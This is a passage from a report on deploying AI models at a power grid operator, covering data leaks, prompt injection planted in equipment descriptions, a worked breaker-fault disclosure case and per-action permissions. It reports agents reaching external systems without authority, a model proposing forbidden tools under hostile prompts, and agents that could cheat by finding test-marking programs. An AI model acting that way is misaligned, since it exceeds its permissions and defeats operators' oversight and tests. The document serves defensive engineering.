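An assistant is useful because it can draw on many sources, which also gives data more ways out.

Confidential data can leak most directly through the prompt, the text that staff type or paste in. An engineer who wants help with a fault may paste in a page of the network model, and if a vendor hosts the assistant, the vendor receives that page. CISA and its partners advise infrastructure owners not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially externally hosted ones. They also recommend software that inspects prompts and outputs. This software detects a file label or a substation's name more easily than a description in someone's own words, so it will stop careless staff more often than those determined to get around it.

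Retrieved documents are a less obvious way for confidential data to leak. An assistant that answers from company files first searches them and then adds the relevant passages to the prompt. If the search uses an account that can open every file, a contractor who asks about a substation's opening hours may get an answer that draws on its wiring diagram. Instructing the model not to reveal such passages is a weak safeguard. The search should run with the access rights of the person asking, so that the model never receives passages that person isn't allowed to read.

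An outsider can also hide an instruction in text that the model will read, such as a supplier's manual, and the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection. Mylonas and colleagues tested it by planting instructions in descriptions of grid equipment. Their control layer treated the text as data rather than as commands, and no forbidden or unapproved action followed.

Tool calls are the requests that an agent sends to other software. An agent that can search the web might disclose the grid's switch positions in a query. Operators can limit such leaks by allowing only a short list of approved tools that accept inputs in a fixed format. If a tool's only input is the name of one of 60 substations, each call can carry about six bits of information, little more than one letter of text, whereas a free-text input can carry a whole page. An assistant that reads both restricted files and text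 from outsiders should not have a tool with an outside connection, because a command hidden in the outside text could make it send out restricted data. CISA and its partners also recommend tracking how much data leaves, by device and by account.

Confidential information can also leak through the vendor's logs. A hosted service may keep prompts and replies for troubleshooting or training, and after a few months anyone who reads them can see which weaknesses the operator's engineers have been worrying about. The contract's terms on data use and deletion should therefore name prompts, replies, retrieved passages and tool results. An assistant on the operator's own server can leak the same kind of information if it sends error reports to the vendor.

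Running the model on site closes several of these routes but may mean using a weaker model. Trashchenkov notes that data rules and the need to work offline often lead engineers to use smaller open models, which had the widest range of scores in his tests. For narrow tasks, the loss in performance may be small. Mylonas and colleagues ran four fairly small models on their own hardware, and with the control layer in place, these completed 90 to 94 per cent of tasks.

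### When secrecy conflicts with a warning

Suppose the assistant has standing instructions to keep grid data confidential and to report any danger to people or supply. While summarising alarms, it finds that a circuit breaker on a line shared with a neighbouring utility has lost the gas pressure it needs to open. If the line short-circuits, current will keep flowing through the breaker until slower backup protection disconnects a larger part of both grids. The neighbouring utility could prepare by relying less on the line, but it does not know that the breaker has a fault.

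Developers try to train models to rank the company's standing instructions first, the user's requests second, and anything written in a document third. This ranking does not help here because both instructions come from the company. Models also do not follow such rankings reliably. Under hostile prompts, the model in the Greek study proposed a forbidden tool 15 times, and the control layer blocked it each time. Mylonas and colleagues also cite NRT-Bench, a test of language models operating a simulated nuclear plant, in which added safeguards helped some models more than others. The operator should therefore decide in advance how to resolve such a conflict and build that decision into the software around the model.

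The assistant could refuse to disclose anything, in which case the neighbour might learn of the fault six hours later in a routine exchange. It could be free to disclose whatever it judges useful, and send a message within ten seconds. Or it could alert a named duty officer, who checks the alarm and telephones the neighbour within four minutes. Suppose the line has one short circuit a year on average, but one every ten hours in a severe storm. The table shows the chance that a short circuit happens before the neighbour knows. (All these figures are invented.)

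| Response | Delay | On an ordinary day | In a severe storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 6 hours | 0.07% | 45% |
| Free disclosure | 10 seconds | 0.00003% | 0.03% |
| Alert to duty officer | 4 minutes | 0.0008% | 0.7% |

Refusing to tell a neighbour about a danger is indefensible in a storm. Letting the assistant disclose freely is the fastest option, but it would also send out the assistant's mistakes. In the Greek study, the model chose the wrong data or inputs in about 3.5 per cent of the runs that tested this. A neighbour that received a few false warnings would start to ignore them. A model that explains a danger in its own words may also disclose more than the neighbour needs, such as which other breakers have the same defect.

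The duty officer is the best choice under two conditions. First, staff write the message template in advance, and it includes only the name of the line, a statement that the breaker cannot open, the time of the alarm and a number to call. An ordinary program fills in these details from the SCADA system, so the model cannot add anything. Second, the alert goes to the operator on shift if the officer has not responded within two minutes. Otherwise, if the officer had left the desk, the procedure would have the same effect as a refusal.

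Suppose a caller reaches the assistant through a line meant for neighbouring control rooms, falsely claims that a breaker has failed, and asks for the network model, saying it is needed to prevent a blackout.

An assistant that always refuses would withhold information from this caller, but also from a neighbour with a real emergency. An assistant that can disclose freely cannot tell who is calling, and the caller can keep trying new stories until one works. In the third arrangement, the assistant passes the request to the duty officer, who rings back as the emergency release rule requires. The caller cannot trigger a prepared message by describing a fault, because the program creates one only when the operator's own instruments show the fault. Even if the caller fooled the officer during a real fault, the message would reveal only the state of one line.

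The assistant should give every caller the same reply saying that the duty officer will ring back. If it replied differently when it knew of a fault, a caller could name one line after another and learn which had a problem. Callers could still waste the officer's time with twenty false emergencies during a storm. The alert screen should therefore group repeated calls and put instrument alerts above them.

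### When agents go beyond their authority

In several cases in 2026, AI developers' own agents reached external systems without authority, including the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. These cases are a reason to doubt that instructions alone will keep an agent within its task. None was a grid incident, and they do not show that an agent could open a circuit breaker.

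Trashchenkov reached a similar view while working on a more modest problem, how to keep agents from cheating on his tests. An agent might find and use the program that marks the answers, and nothing forces it to obey a written rule against this. He concluded that isolation has to be "structural rather than instructional", so he removed the answers and the marking program from the agent's working area. He acknowledges that an agent might still find them by searching the rest of the computer, and recommends stronger separation for competitive use.

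For the operator's assistant, this means granting permissions action by action and enforcing them outside the model.

| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Search procedures | Allowed, with the access rights of the person asking |
| Run a study on a copy of the grid data | Allowed, up to a fixed number of steps |
| Draft a switching plan | Allowed, but staff study and approve the plan as usual |
| Send a message outside the company | The duty officer sends it |
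| Operate equipment or change a relay's settings | Impossible, because no connection exists |
| Change its own permissions or delete log entries | Impossible, because its account lacks the rights |

Approval also has to be specific. In the system that Mylonas and colleagues built, an approval works once, expires after a set time and covers only the exact action and inputs that the person saw. The assistant should have its own account, because an operator's login would give it all of that operator's permissions.

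The network should block every connection that the assistant does not need, including those to the internet and to the SCADA system. The assistant can work from the copy of the data that arrives over a one-way link. The vendor's development and test systems need the same isolation if they hold the operator's data or passwords, since the 2026 cases involved developers' own agents. Keeping working passwords off those systems would be safer still.

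The operator can check the isolation without waiting for an agent to test it. A small program on the assistant's server could try every day to reach an outside address and the SCADA system, and alert the security team if either attempt succeeds.
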